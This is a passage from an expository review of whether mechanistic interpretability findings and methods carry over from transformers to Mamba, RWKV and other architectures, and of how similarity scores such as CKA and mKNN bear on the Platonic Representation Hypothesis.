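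Tuning is a less obvious form of search. To run a method on a new architecture, a researcher usually has to choose the layer, the dictionary size and the threshold for calling something a feature. If the researcher keeps adjusting these until the method works on Mamba, an unsound method is more likely to pass. Mayo doesn't object to all searching, though. Police may search thousands of records for a DNA match, but they know that a crime took place and that the matching procedure is reliable, so the search is unlikely to produce a false match. For similar reasons, adjusting a method on a network with a known, planted algorithm is harmless, provided that the researcher fixes the settings before turning to networks whose structure is unknown.

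Mayo recommends two remedies from statistics, preregistration and corrections for the number of things tried. For a claim of generality, researchers would name the architectures, the settings and the standard for passing before running the method, and would include at least one network in which the method should find nothing.

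## Whether findings and methods carry over from transformers to other architectures

The premise that a sound method will probably work on other architectures depends partly on how similar the networks are. Most of the evidence on their similarity comes from tests of the universality hypothesis.

### The same family of algorithms, but different members

Chris Olah and colleagues brought the universality hypothesis into mechanistic interpretability in 2020. They had found units that detect curves, and units that detect borders between fine and coarse detail, in the early layers of many image models. Similar circuits produced these units in different models. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look for its entries in each new model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few socially important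 models and hope that those stopped changing every year.

But photographs are full of curves, so the agreement between image models could come as much from the pictures as from anything general about how networks learn. A cleaner test uses a task with solutions that mathematicians already understand. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine elements of a group, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Given two rearrangements a and b, the network has to output ab, the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing both.

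Mathematicians can write each element of a group as a matrix, in such a way that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. They call such a translation a representation, and write the matrix for a as ρ(a). Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks used these matrices in three steps:

1. Look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)), where tr means the sum of the entries on the diagonal and c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c.

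The score is highest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. In the special case of modular addition, ρ(a) can be a rotation by 2πka/n, where n is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. The score is then 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

There is strong evidence that this structure is real, meaning that the networks both learned it and used it. In the most closely studied network, removing the part of the activations that carried ρ(ab) for one representation raised the loss (a measure of error) from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the relevant neurons with the exact matrix entries made the network more accurate.

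Chughtai and colleagues then examined seven groups and two architectures, a transformer and a plain network with one hidden layer and no attention, with four training runs of each. Every network used the three-step algorithm. But a group has several basic representations, and the networks learned different ones even when the architecture and training data were identical. In 50 runs of the plain network on the rearrangement task, most learned the same two representations, but some learned different ones or a larger number. The transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the plain networks, despite having more parameters.

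Chughtai and colleagues describe this as evidence for weak universality (networks share general principles) and against strong universality (networks share specific features and circuits). This means that accurate reports of which representation a network uses will often differ between two training runs of the same architecture. If a method gives different results on a transformer and a Mamba model, the difference is therefore hard to interpret until someone has measured how much the results differ between two transformers.

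How alike two networks look also depends on how detailed the description is. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that networks use for modular addition. Both place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which adds their angles. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average points in the direction of half the sum of the angles, or in exactly the opposite direction, which is enough to work out the answer. Averaging is convenient because the remaining steps need only absolute values, which an ordinary layer computes easily, rather than multiplication.

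*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level, though a method that lists the steps of a computation should tell them apart. In a Pizza network that adds numbers modulo 59, for example, neurons with frequency 15 that respond strongly to a number also respond strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 is about 3.9. Each such cluster of neurons gives something like a remainder after division, and several rough remainders together determine the answer. The Clock network examined in the paper shows the same pattern.

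Both descriptions can be true. But a researcher who wants agreement between architectures can nearly always get it by describing the networks more abstractly, until the description fits any network that computes the sums correctly. Agreement is better evidence when the researcher has fixed the level of detail in advance.

### When a mechanism appears, and where

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways two language models might share a mechanism. The mechanism might do the same job in both, develop at the same point in training, occupy the same position, connect in the same way to other components, or correspond to the same region of weight space.

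Trott examined the development and position of a very simple mechanism, the attention head that attends to the previous token. He used four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights). At 16 points in training, Trott fed each network sentences from ten English stories and calculated how much of its attention each head gave to the previous token.

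Heads of this kind appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and more sharply. Two larger models also tended to resemble each other more than two smaller ones did, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would predict.

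The position of the heads varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others, and the layer varied even more across model sizes. So the finding that a model has a head that attends to the previous token carries over to a new run, but the finding that the head is in layer 3 often does not, although both may be accurate about the original model. Trott measured only where the heads attend and didn't test whether the models' predictions depend on them, so the study shows that the attention pattern recurs but not whether its function does.

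### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

All of Trott's models are transformers. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a Mamba model of similar size, Mamba-130M. Mamba has hardly any counterpart to a transformer's neurons, so they compared SAE features. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the output of each layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba, and ran both models on the same million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature, from any layer, whose activity correlated with it most closely.

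The best of nearly 600,000 candidates will look fairly good by luck alone, so the result means little without controls. Wang and colleagues used three:

| Pythia-160M features matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A random dictionary of the same size and sparsity | almost always under 0.20 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with a retrained SAE | 0.806 |

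The bottom row shows how noisy the measurement is: retraining the SAE on the same network lowers the average from 1 to 0.806. Changing the network's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture by only 0.044 more. Over 60 percent of Pythia's features matched Mamba's about as well as they matched the second Pythia's. Matching features also sat at similar relative depths, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

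This is much better evidence than a bare report that an SAE "works on Mamba", because the seed control shows how much agreement to expect when the architecture stays the same. The result also holds for larger models. At 2.8 billion parameters, the Mamba match rose to 0.792, compared with 0.847 for a different training run of Pythia and 0.878 for a retrained SAE. Changing the architecture now lowered the match more than changing the training run did (0.055 against 0.031).

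RWKV looked less similar to Pythia than Mamba did. Pythia's features had an average best match of 0.61 in a small RWKV model. In the other direction, RWKV's features averaged 0.49 in Pythia, compared with 0.74 for Mamba's. Without a second RWKV run for comparison, it is hard to say whether the architecture, the training or a poorer dictionary caused the difference. But it would be wrong to treat the Mamba figure as typical of non-transformer architectures.

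The closest matches are the least interesting, because Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a correlation close to 1 were mostly very simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pythia and Mamba split text into the same tokens, and each model assigns every token its own input vector. A direction for "(" might therefore turn up in any network that represents tokens distinctly, whatever it has learned. The random dictionary doesn't rule this out, because it replaces only the SAE and doesn't show what an untrained Mamba would yield. A feature for the phrase "more or less", which matched at 0.83, is harder to explain this way because it depends on several tokens in a row.

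Correlation can understate the similarity between complex features, because two features can respond to the same theme but to different degrees on different examples. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture. A low correlation could mean that the other architecture lacked the feature, or only that the feature was abstract.

A more recent comparison shows how easily a similar procedure can give an impressive number. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, matched features of Mamba-130m with those of Pythia-70m over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and reported that 99.98 percent of the Mamba features aligned. Their score was the Jaccard similarity:

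J = (tokens on which both features are active) ÷ (tokens on which at least one is active)

They counted a pair as aligned if J was above 0.35, a threshold they chose after seeing that the scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.41. Even the closest pair, at 0.41, disagreed on most of the tokens where either was active.

Whether 0.35 is a high score depends on how often the features are active. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance, while two that are each active on 1 percent would score 0.005. Nagaraj and colleagues leave the chance distribution to future work. They also acknowledge that the Pythia dictionary was more than twice the size of the Mamba one, which gives each Mamba feature more chances of a good match. They conclude that methods developed for transformers will probably transfer to state-space models "with high fidelity", but the test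 can't support that conclusion because its threshold is so low that nearly every feature passes, whether the match reflects shared structure or coincidence.

### How Mamba copies from earlier text

Universality applies to circuits as well as features, and the usual example of a circuit is induction. When a text contains A followed by B and later contains A again, a language model tends to predict B. Transformers do this with two attention heads. An earlier head copies information about A onto the token B. At the second A, a later head attends to the token carrying this information and predicts B.

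Mamba has no attention heads but can do the same task. To trace how, Wang and colleagues replaced activations along one path at a time with values from a slightly different text. Replacing the state in layer 17 had the largest effect, lowering the score for B by 8 to 10 points, compared with at most 2 for layer 20, the next most important layer.

They then found that the information enters that state at the token after B. Replacing the input to the state at B had no effect, while replacing it at the next token lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. A small convolution at the start of each Mamba layer, which blends the last few tokens, had combined A and B and passed them to the state together, one token late. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. They saw signs of it in another task, but do not know why it develops.

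Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found nearly the same thing by a different method. They trained small networks of seven architectures from scratch on a recall task. The network reads a list of keys and values, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then a key such as "C", and must produce the value that followed it. Attention and Based, a hybrid that alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that needs less compute, were both essentially perfect. Mamba gave the correct answer an average probability of 90 percent, and a recurrent design called DeltaNet did nearly as well. The other three did much worse.

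To find the mechanism, they corrupted the key in the list, which ruined the network's answer, then restored the original activations one token at a time, just before the second layer. If restoring them at the value repairs the answer, the network must have stored the key there, as induction requires. In the largest attention model, corruption cut the probability of the correct answer from 100 percent to 5, and restoring the value token returned it to 100. In the largest Mamba model, restoring the value token did nothing, but restoring the final query token raised the probability from 5 percent to 90.

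Arora and colleagues first concluded from this evidence that Mamba does not use induction, but revised that conclusion after looking inside the layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the short convolution in the first layer moved the key's information to the next key in the list, which is the token right after the value. Wang and colleagues saw the information arrive at the same position. Mamba had associated the key with its value and retrieved the value within a single layer, so an intervention between layers came too late to reveal the association.

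The agreement between these two studies is more convincing than most of the agreement between architectures. One team studied a language model trained on ordinary text, while the other studied tiny networks trained on artificial lists, and they used different interventions. An artifact of the training text or of one team's procedure would be unlikely to appear in both studies. However, both teams studied Mamba, so their results confirm a claim only about that architecture.

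Whether Mamba and a transformer share the induction algorithm depends partly on how induction is defined. Arora and colleagues count a mechanism as induction if it first associates the key with the value and then retrieves the association, and Mamba's mechanism does this. It would not count under a definition that requires the association to be stored at the value.

How a model does recall depends on the task as well as the architecture, and even Mamba has no single method. Arora and colleagues also built a harder version of the recall task in which related words can be far apart, as in "John had some chicken". Without its short convolutions, Mamba could not learn the simple lists at all, but it still reached 93 percent on the harder task. It did so by storing the association at the value and retrieving it in a later layer, much as a transformer does.

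### Running transformer methods on Mamba and RWKV

The discussion so far has been about whether networks share structure. General success is a separate matter of whether methods developed on transformers still score well on their usual tests when applied to other architectures. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tried three of these methods on Mamba and RWKV and found that they largely worked with little or no modification.

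Their steering experiments used pairs of multiple-choice answers, one of which shows a behavior such as sycophancy and one of which doesn't. The steering vector for a layer is the difference between the average activations:

v = (average activation when the answer shows the behavior) − (average activation when it does not)

Adding a multiple of the steering vector v to the activations while the model runs should make the behavior more or less likely. Paulo and colleagues tried this for seven behaviors on Mamba 2.8B and on BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text. The largest shift in the probability of an answer showing the behavior was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering barely changed sycophancy or refusal in either model. It had a smaller but more consistent effect on a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model than on Llama 2 of the same size.

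These effects are modest, even though the team reported the layer that responded most in each model. Selecting layers this way doesn't undermine the comparison, because the team did it for both architectures, but it makes the method look more effective in both.

Paulo and colleagues expected recurrent networks to be easier to steer than transformers because they compress all earlier input into a compact state, but they were not easier to steer with the usual method of changing activations. The researchers could also steer the state itself. In one example, a single change to an RWKV model's state made it write its story about a dog in French. Steering both the state and the activations had only slightly more effect than steering one of them, probably because changing the activations already changes the state.

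The tuned lens is a way of reading a model's provisional prediction from a middle layer. In these models each layer adds its output to a running total:

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

where hₗ is the total on entering layer l and Fₗ is what the layer computes. A simple version, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and decodes hₗ as if it were the final output. The tuned lens first applies a small correction, Aₗhₗ + bₗ, which a researcher trains so that the decoded prediction resembles the model's final one. On three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV model, the tuned lens beat the logit lens at every layer and became steadily more accurate with depth, as it does in transformers.

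In Mamba's earliest layers, the lens returned the token the model had just read instead of a guess at the next one. This happened because these Mamba models use the same matrix to encode tokens at the input and decode them at the output, while the other models in the comparison don't. Somebody who had studied only Mamba might have built a theory about how it remembers its input. As supporters of comparing architectures would hope, the comparison showed that the result came from a quirk of one design.

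In the third experiment, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could still identify the truth on hard Bob questions. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

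Six types of probe trained this way averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 in Mamba and between 0.52 and 0.75 in the transformer. Every type did at least slightly better in Mamba. A related technique, which flags answers as suspicious when the probe readings look unusual, did slightly worse in Mamba (0.76 to 0.82, against 0.81 to 0.85 in the transformer). Contrast-consistent search, a probing method that learns without labels, fell to 0.54 in both architectures when the researchers trained it on Alice and Bob prompts together.

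How much these results support the methods depends on the claim. The probes show that information about the truth is present in both architectures, but not that either model uses it. Steering intervenes on the model, so it gives some evidence of use, but the effects are small and many other explanations remain possible. The tuned lens was almost certain to pass. Researchers train it to imitate the final output, and each layer leaves less for the model to add, so its predictions would likely improve with depth in almost any network that keeps a running total. Paulo and colleagues note that the method depends only on this running total, with a standard rescaling step before each layer, and that Mamba and RWKV share this design with transformers.

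They did not try any circuit-level methods, which produce more detailed claims and, as the induction example suggests, are more likely to need rebuilding for each architecture.

### When failure to transfer is no fault of the method

Some methods are designed for one architecture. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built theirs around Δ, a quantity in Mamba that controls how strongly each new token changes the state. They looked for a bottleneck in the flow of information and chose layer 20 of Mamba-130M. Disabling that layer disturbed the model's output hundreds of times more than disabling either neighboring layer. They then amplified the directions in the layer that varied most and whose removal did the most damage.

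Sunku Mohan and colleagues report that this raised scores by an average of 8.27 percent across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. Six of the seven models are versions of Mamba, so the result shows only narrow generality. The figures for the original Mamba are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average gain of 23.32 percent but a largest gain of 17.5 percent, on a test of instruction following, and an ablation table shows no gain on that same test, with accuracy at 72.5 percent both before and after. They later retrained a redesigned Mamba that did better on long texts, but they made seven changes at once and did not test them separately, so the improvement is weak evidence about the bottleneck in particular.

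These are reasons for doubt, but none of them has to do with transformers. Nobody can run the method on a transformer, because a transformer has no Δ, but that has no bearing on whether the bottleneck in Mamba is real. Similarly, methods that read attention heads can't be run on Mamba, which moves information between tokens without attention, and that has no bearing on whether what they find in transformers is real.

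A harder case arises when a method runs on the new architecture but detects nothing. In the restoration experiment on Mamba, for example, the measurement correctly showed that the value token did not contain the key's information. Concluding that Mamba never associates keys with values would have been a mistake, because it assumes that any association must take place across two layers, as it does in a transformer.

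Researchers can often find out which explanation is right. They can examine the model at a finer scale, as Arora and colleagues did when they looked inside the layer, or they can train or build a Mamba model whose algorithm is already known and try the method on that. If the method recovers the known algorithm but finds nothing in an ordinary Mamba model, the ordinary model probably computes things differently. If it misses the known algorithm too, it doesn't work on Mamba, although it may still give correct results on transformers.

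A sound method is therefore fairly likely to pass on a new architecture if passing only takes a decent score on a broad test, such as steering a behavior or matching simple features. It may be quite unlikely to pass if it has to return the same detailed circuit. Someone who uses one probability for both will give too much weight to success on the broad tests and to disagreement on the detailed ones.

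### What the architectures still have in common

The argument from generality also needs the architectures to be independent tests, and on this point the evidence is much less encouraging. The comparisons changed one thing at a time, which is good experimental practice but leaves a great deal the same:

| Study | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Chughtai and colleagues | Attention or none, the group, the seed | The type of task, the training recipe |
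| Trott | The seed, the size | The transformer design, the training text |
| Wang and colleagues | Transformer or Mamba | The training text, the tokens, the running total, the SAE recipe |
| Arora and colleagues | The part that moves information between tokens | The artificial tasks, the rest of the network |
| Paulo and colleagues | Transformer, Mamba or RWKV | The training text in the closest comparisons, the running total |

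All the language models in these studies also learned by predicting the next token. The largest has about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

To test whether architecture affects what a network learns, Wang and colleagues needed Pythia and Mamba to be trained on the same text. Otherwise, they could not have attributed any difference to the architecture. But shared text can also produce the same artifacts in both models, so their agreement is weaker evidence that SAEs find real structure than it would be if the models had been trained on different text.

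Repeating a comparison on different text doesn't rule out that the matches come from the text rather than the models. Wang and colleagues repeated theirs with computer code and with general web pages, and the average match with Mamba rose to about 0.74 on each, so the result doesn't depend on one collection of documents. But both models received the same documents each time. If a dictionary can pick up patterns from the text alone, it would have picked up the same ones in both.

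The running total is another common cause, shared by all seven architectures that Arora and colleagues tested. Researchers train most SAEs on it, compute most steering vectors from it and apply the tuned lens to it. Even if one of these methods also works on Mamba or RWKV, its findings could therefore still be by-products of the running total.

Researchers also tend to reuse the same behaviors, prompts and measures when they move to a new architecture, often deliberately. Paulo and colleagues used lightly modified versions of the original code for both the tuned lens and the experiments on false answers. This makes the scores comparable, but if the original test was too easy, the new one will be too easy in the same way.

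As Trott points out, the models available for testing are also not a representative sample of the possible ones, because people build models for particular research or commercial purposes. A design has to be good at predicting text before anyone trains a large version of it, and designers borrow whatever worked in earlier models. Interpretability researchers became interested in Mamba and RWKV because these models perform about as well as transformers, and they may do so partly because they share components with transformers.

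The plain networks in Chughtai and colleagues' study differ more from transformers, since they have a single hidden layer and no attention. Their agreement with transformers is therefore hard to attribute to a quirk of architecture, and the team confirmed the agreement by removing parts of the computation. But the tasks are tiny and have exact mathematical solutions, whereas language may allow many more ways of doing roughly the same thing.

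Testing methods on diffusion language models would remove a different common cause, generating text one token after another. These models fill in many positions at once and refine the whole text over several passes. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have developed and tested interpretability methods overwhelmingly on transformers that predict the next token, and they still lack a mechanistic understanding of diffusion models. Some methods need rethinking before they can be used on these models, because many studies use the predicted next token to measure what the model is doing, and a diffusion model may be settling several tokens at once.

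A diffusion language model can be a transformer, so a researcher could change the training objective while keeping the architecture and training text the same. If the diffusion model's SAE features matched those of a transformer trained to predict the next token about as well as features match between two training runs with different seeds, next-token prediction would be an unlikely source of the features. Studying another recurrent network trained to predict the next token would not test this, because the objective would be the same.

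## What similarity scores between networks do and do not show

Wang and colleagues had to train a dictionary of features for each model before they could compare Pythia with Mamba. Similarity scores compare activations directly, without dictionaries. These scores are also the main evidence for the best-known claim about agreement between networks, that capable AI models of all kinds are converging on one way of representing the world.

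### Comparing networks without matching their neurons

Researchers can't usually pair off the neurons of two networks. One network may represent a photograph with 768 numbers and another with 4,096, and even two training runs of the same design put their neurons in different orders. But researchers can run both networks on the same thousand photographs and check which photographs produce similar activations within each network. If each network produces similar activations for a beagle and a poodle, and quite different ones for a truck, then the two networks have a similar pattern of similarities among those three photographs, no matter how many neurons they have.

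The most widely used score of this kind is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks. Let X be a table of activations with a row for each of the n inputs and a column for each of the first network's neurons, after subtracting each column's average. Let Y be the same table for the second network. Linear CKA is

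CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY measures how strongly one neuron in the first network varies together with one neuron in the second. The same number comes out if one instead makes an n × n table for each network, showing how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, and measures the angle between the two tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1. It stays the same if someone rotates a network's activations or multiplies them all by a constant.

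Earlier scores were insensitive to many more differences. Some stayed the same after any reversible linear change to the activations, including stretching some directions and squashing others. Kornblith and colleagues showed that no score with this property can measure similarity meaningfully when the activations have more dimensions than there are inputs. CKA doesn't have this problem, and reliably matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights.

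Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) is simpler. For each input i, the researcher lists the k other inputs with the closest activations in each network, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and counts how many appear on both lists:

mKNN = average over all inputs of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| ÷ k

If k is 10 and two networks share three neighbours on average, the score is 0.3. The score depends only on the order of the distances. If the second network's distances were in the same order as the first's but the large ones were much larger, mKNN would still be 1, while CKA could fall well below 1.

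### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images and text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and under the hypothesis, larger models trained on more of them get closer to representing the reality that produced them.

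Huh and colleagues measured mKNN between 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs and tested each model on 19 classification tasks. Models that solved more of the tasks also resembled each other more. This comparison crosses architectures, since 61 of the models were convolutional networks called ResNets and 17 were vision transformers. But ResNets, like transformers, carry information forward in a running total. Some of the ResNets were also trained on synthetic images, so part of the agreement among the strong models may reflect training on ordinary photographs.

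The more surprising evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and calculated mKNN with k = 10. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, and the relationship was roughly linear. However, all the models were transformers, so the result provides little evidence about similarity across architectures.

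The highest score was 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Many models learn by telling apart things that occur together from things that don't. In an idealized version, the similarity that such a model assigns to two things a and b approaches

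log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant. If dogs and leashes appear together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. Now suppose that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, and that no two events produce the same image or caption. The probabilities are then the same in both modalities, so both models learn the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only without such losses.

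"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" uses mKNN, chosen after CKA had shown only a "very weak trend". The paper discloses this and explains that CKA also depends on exactly how dissimilar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. That reason is sensible, but choosing a measure after seeing another one's results is the kind of search that worries Mayo. It would help to know how both scores behave when the networks share no structure.

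### How width inflates CKA

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that CKA rises with network width even when the two sets of activations are unrelated.

Take two networks with d_x and d_y neurons and suppose, for simplicity, that the neurons are all independent with a variance of 1. The true covariance between a neuron in one and a neuron in the other is zero. But a researcher has to estimate it from n inputs, and the estimate is off by a random amount whose square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d_x × d_y such pairs, and CKA adds up their squares, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling:

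expected squared cross-covariance = d_x d_y ÷ (n − 1)

To get from this to a CKA score, one has to divide by the two networks' self-similarity terms. When both have width d and the activations follow a bell curve, the product of these terms is about d(n + d) ÷ (n − 1), so

chance CKA ≈ d ÷ (n + d)

The chance level of mKNN is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on the width. With 1,001 inputs and k = 10, completely unrelated networks would get roughly these scores:

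| Width of both networks | Chance CKA | Chance mKNN |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The CKA column is an approximation, because it divides one average by another and assumes that every neuron varies independently. Neurons in real networks are strongly correlated. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for the average score after randomly re-pairing the inputs. The formula uses the effective number of dimensions instead of the width. If most of the variation in a network with 1,000 neurons lies along about 20 directions, its chance level against a similar network is about 0.02 rather than 0.50. The bias therefore depends on how a network's activations are spread across directions as well as on its size.

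Using more inputs would also lower the chance level. With 100,001 inputs, it would be 0.01 at width 1,000, even if all the neurons were independent. But studies of the Platonic hypothesis typically use 1,024 inputs, and the widest models have about eight times that many dimensions.

Width also inflates the score when two networks have something in common. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in a simple model with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the networks get wider, whatever their true similarity. In pretrained vision transformers that differed within each family only in width, the chance threshold they estimated by shuffling rose with the total width of the pair, with a correlation of 0.88.

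### Picking the best pair of layers

Researchers usually compare every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision model and report the highest score, because nobody knows in advance which layers should resemble each other. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 scores to choose from, and two with 32 layers each give about 1,000. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest of 100 would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2.

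Neighbouring layers in a real network resemble each other, so the effective number of attempts is smaller, but deeper models still get more attempts than shallow ones. Deeper models also tend to be wider, and both depth and width raise their CKA scores.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep the first model's activations as they are and randomly reassign the second model's activations to different inputs, so that a photograph of a bridge might end up paired with a caption about a beagle. This destroys any real correspondence but leaves the width, depth and spread of the activations unchanged. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, search for the best pair again and record its score. After a few hundred repetitions, they take the score that only 5 percent exceed as the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

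calibrated score = (observed score − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. Suppose a pair of small models scores 0.19 with a threshold of 0.10, while a pair of large ones scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50. The large pair seems far more alike, but both calibrated scores are 0.10.

### What survives calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same kind of data, using 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs. For each score, they calculated how closely it tracked the language model's capability:

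| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a curved (RBF) kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A small but steady rise in the score would fit both the raw correlation of 0.86 for CKA and the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how far.

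After calibration, most of the trend in CKA disappeared, so CKA no longer clearly showed that better language models were more similar to vision models. The trend in mKNN hardly changed. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance on both scores.

This weakens the original paper less than it might seem to, because Huh and colleagues based their main result on mKNN, and that result held up. It matters more for other studies that used CKA to argue for convergence.

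Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the models match in how close neighbours are, as well as in which inputs are neighbours. They used a version of CKA with a very narrow kernel, which responds only to distances between inputs that are extremely close together. After calibration, its scores were about zero. They concluded that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods but not on shared distances, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, because models with all the same distances must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true.

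The narrow-kernel test is less convincing than the rest of the study. A kernel that narrow treats almost every pair of inputs as unrelated, so there may have been too little left to detect. The larger result, that width and depth inflate CKA, doesn't depend on this test.

A bias that varies with architecture is worse for arguments from generality than a constant one. If CKA gave 0.5 for every pair of unrelated networks, someone would soon notice. But its chance level varies with width, and wider models also tend to be more capable, so the bias looked like a finding about capable models. Adding more models to the comparison would have made the trend look more convincing. Shuffling exposed the problem without testing any new architectures, and it also showed that much of the agreement was not due to size.

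### Neighbours, distances and trees

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) points out that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. If one score shows convergence and the other doesn't, either difference could be the reason.

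To separate the two, they needed a global score that ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree over n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that two models' trees have in common. This score also generally rose with model size after calibration, and all 204 pairs scored above chance. They concluded that the local part of the Aristotelian hypothesis is wrong, and that models are converging on relations between inputs at both scales.

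They then made both scores gradually stricter about distances. Each shared neighbour or link counted in full only if its rescaled length was the same in both models, and otherwise received the weight

w = exp(−|log(D_A ÷ D_B)| ÷ τ)

where D_A and D_B are the two lengths and τ is now the tolerance. The effect was almost the same at both scales:

| Tolerance τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10 percent | Neighbour agreement left | Tree agreement left |
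|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | under 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss was inevitable because, at the strictest setting shown here, even a 1 percent difference in length removes more than half of a link's weight. The rise with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank. This is more informative than the loss, and it is better evidence than the narrow-kernel result for the claim that models are converging on relations much more than on distances.

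The evidence for convergence at the global scale is weaker. Shi et al. noted the following month that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88 percent of the links that two trees shared, so the tree score was mostly measuring nearest neighbours again. You et al. had reported a correlation of 0.968 between the tree score and mKNN as a sign of convergence at both scales, but a correlation that high would be expected if the two scores largely measured the same thing. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi et al. could not establish that they increased with model size.

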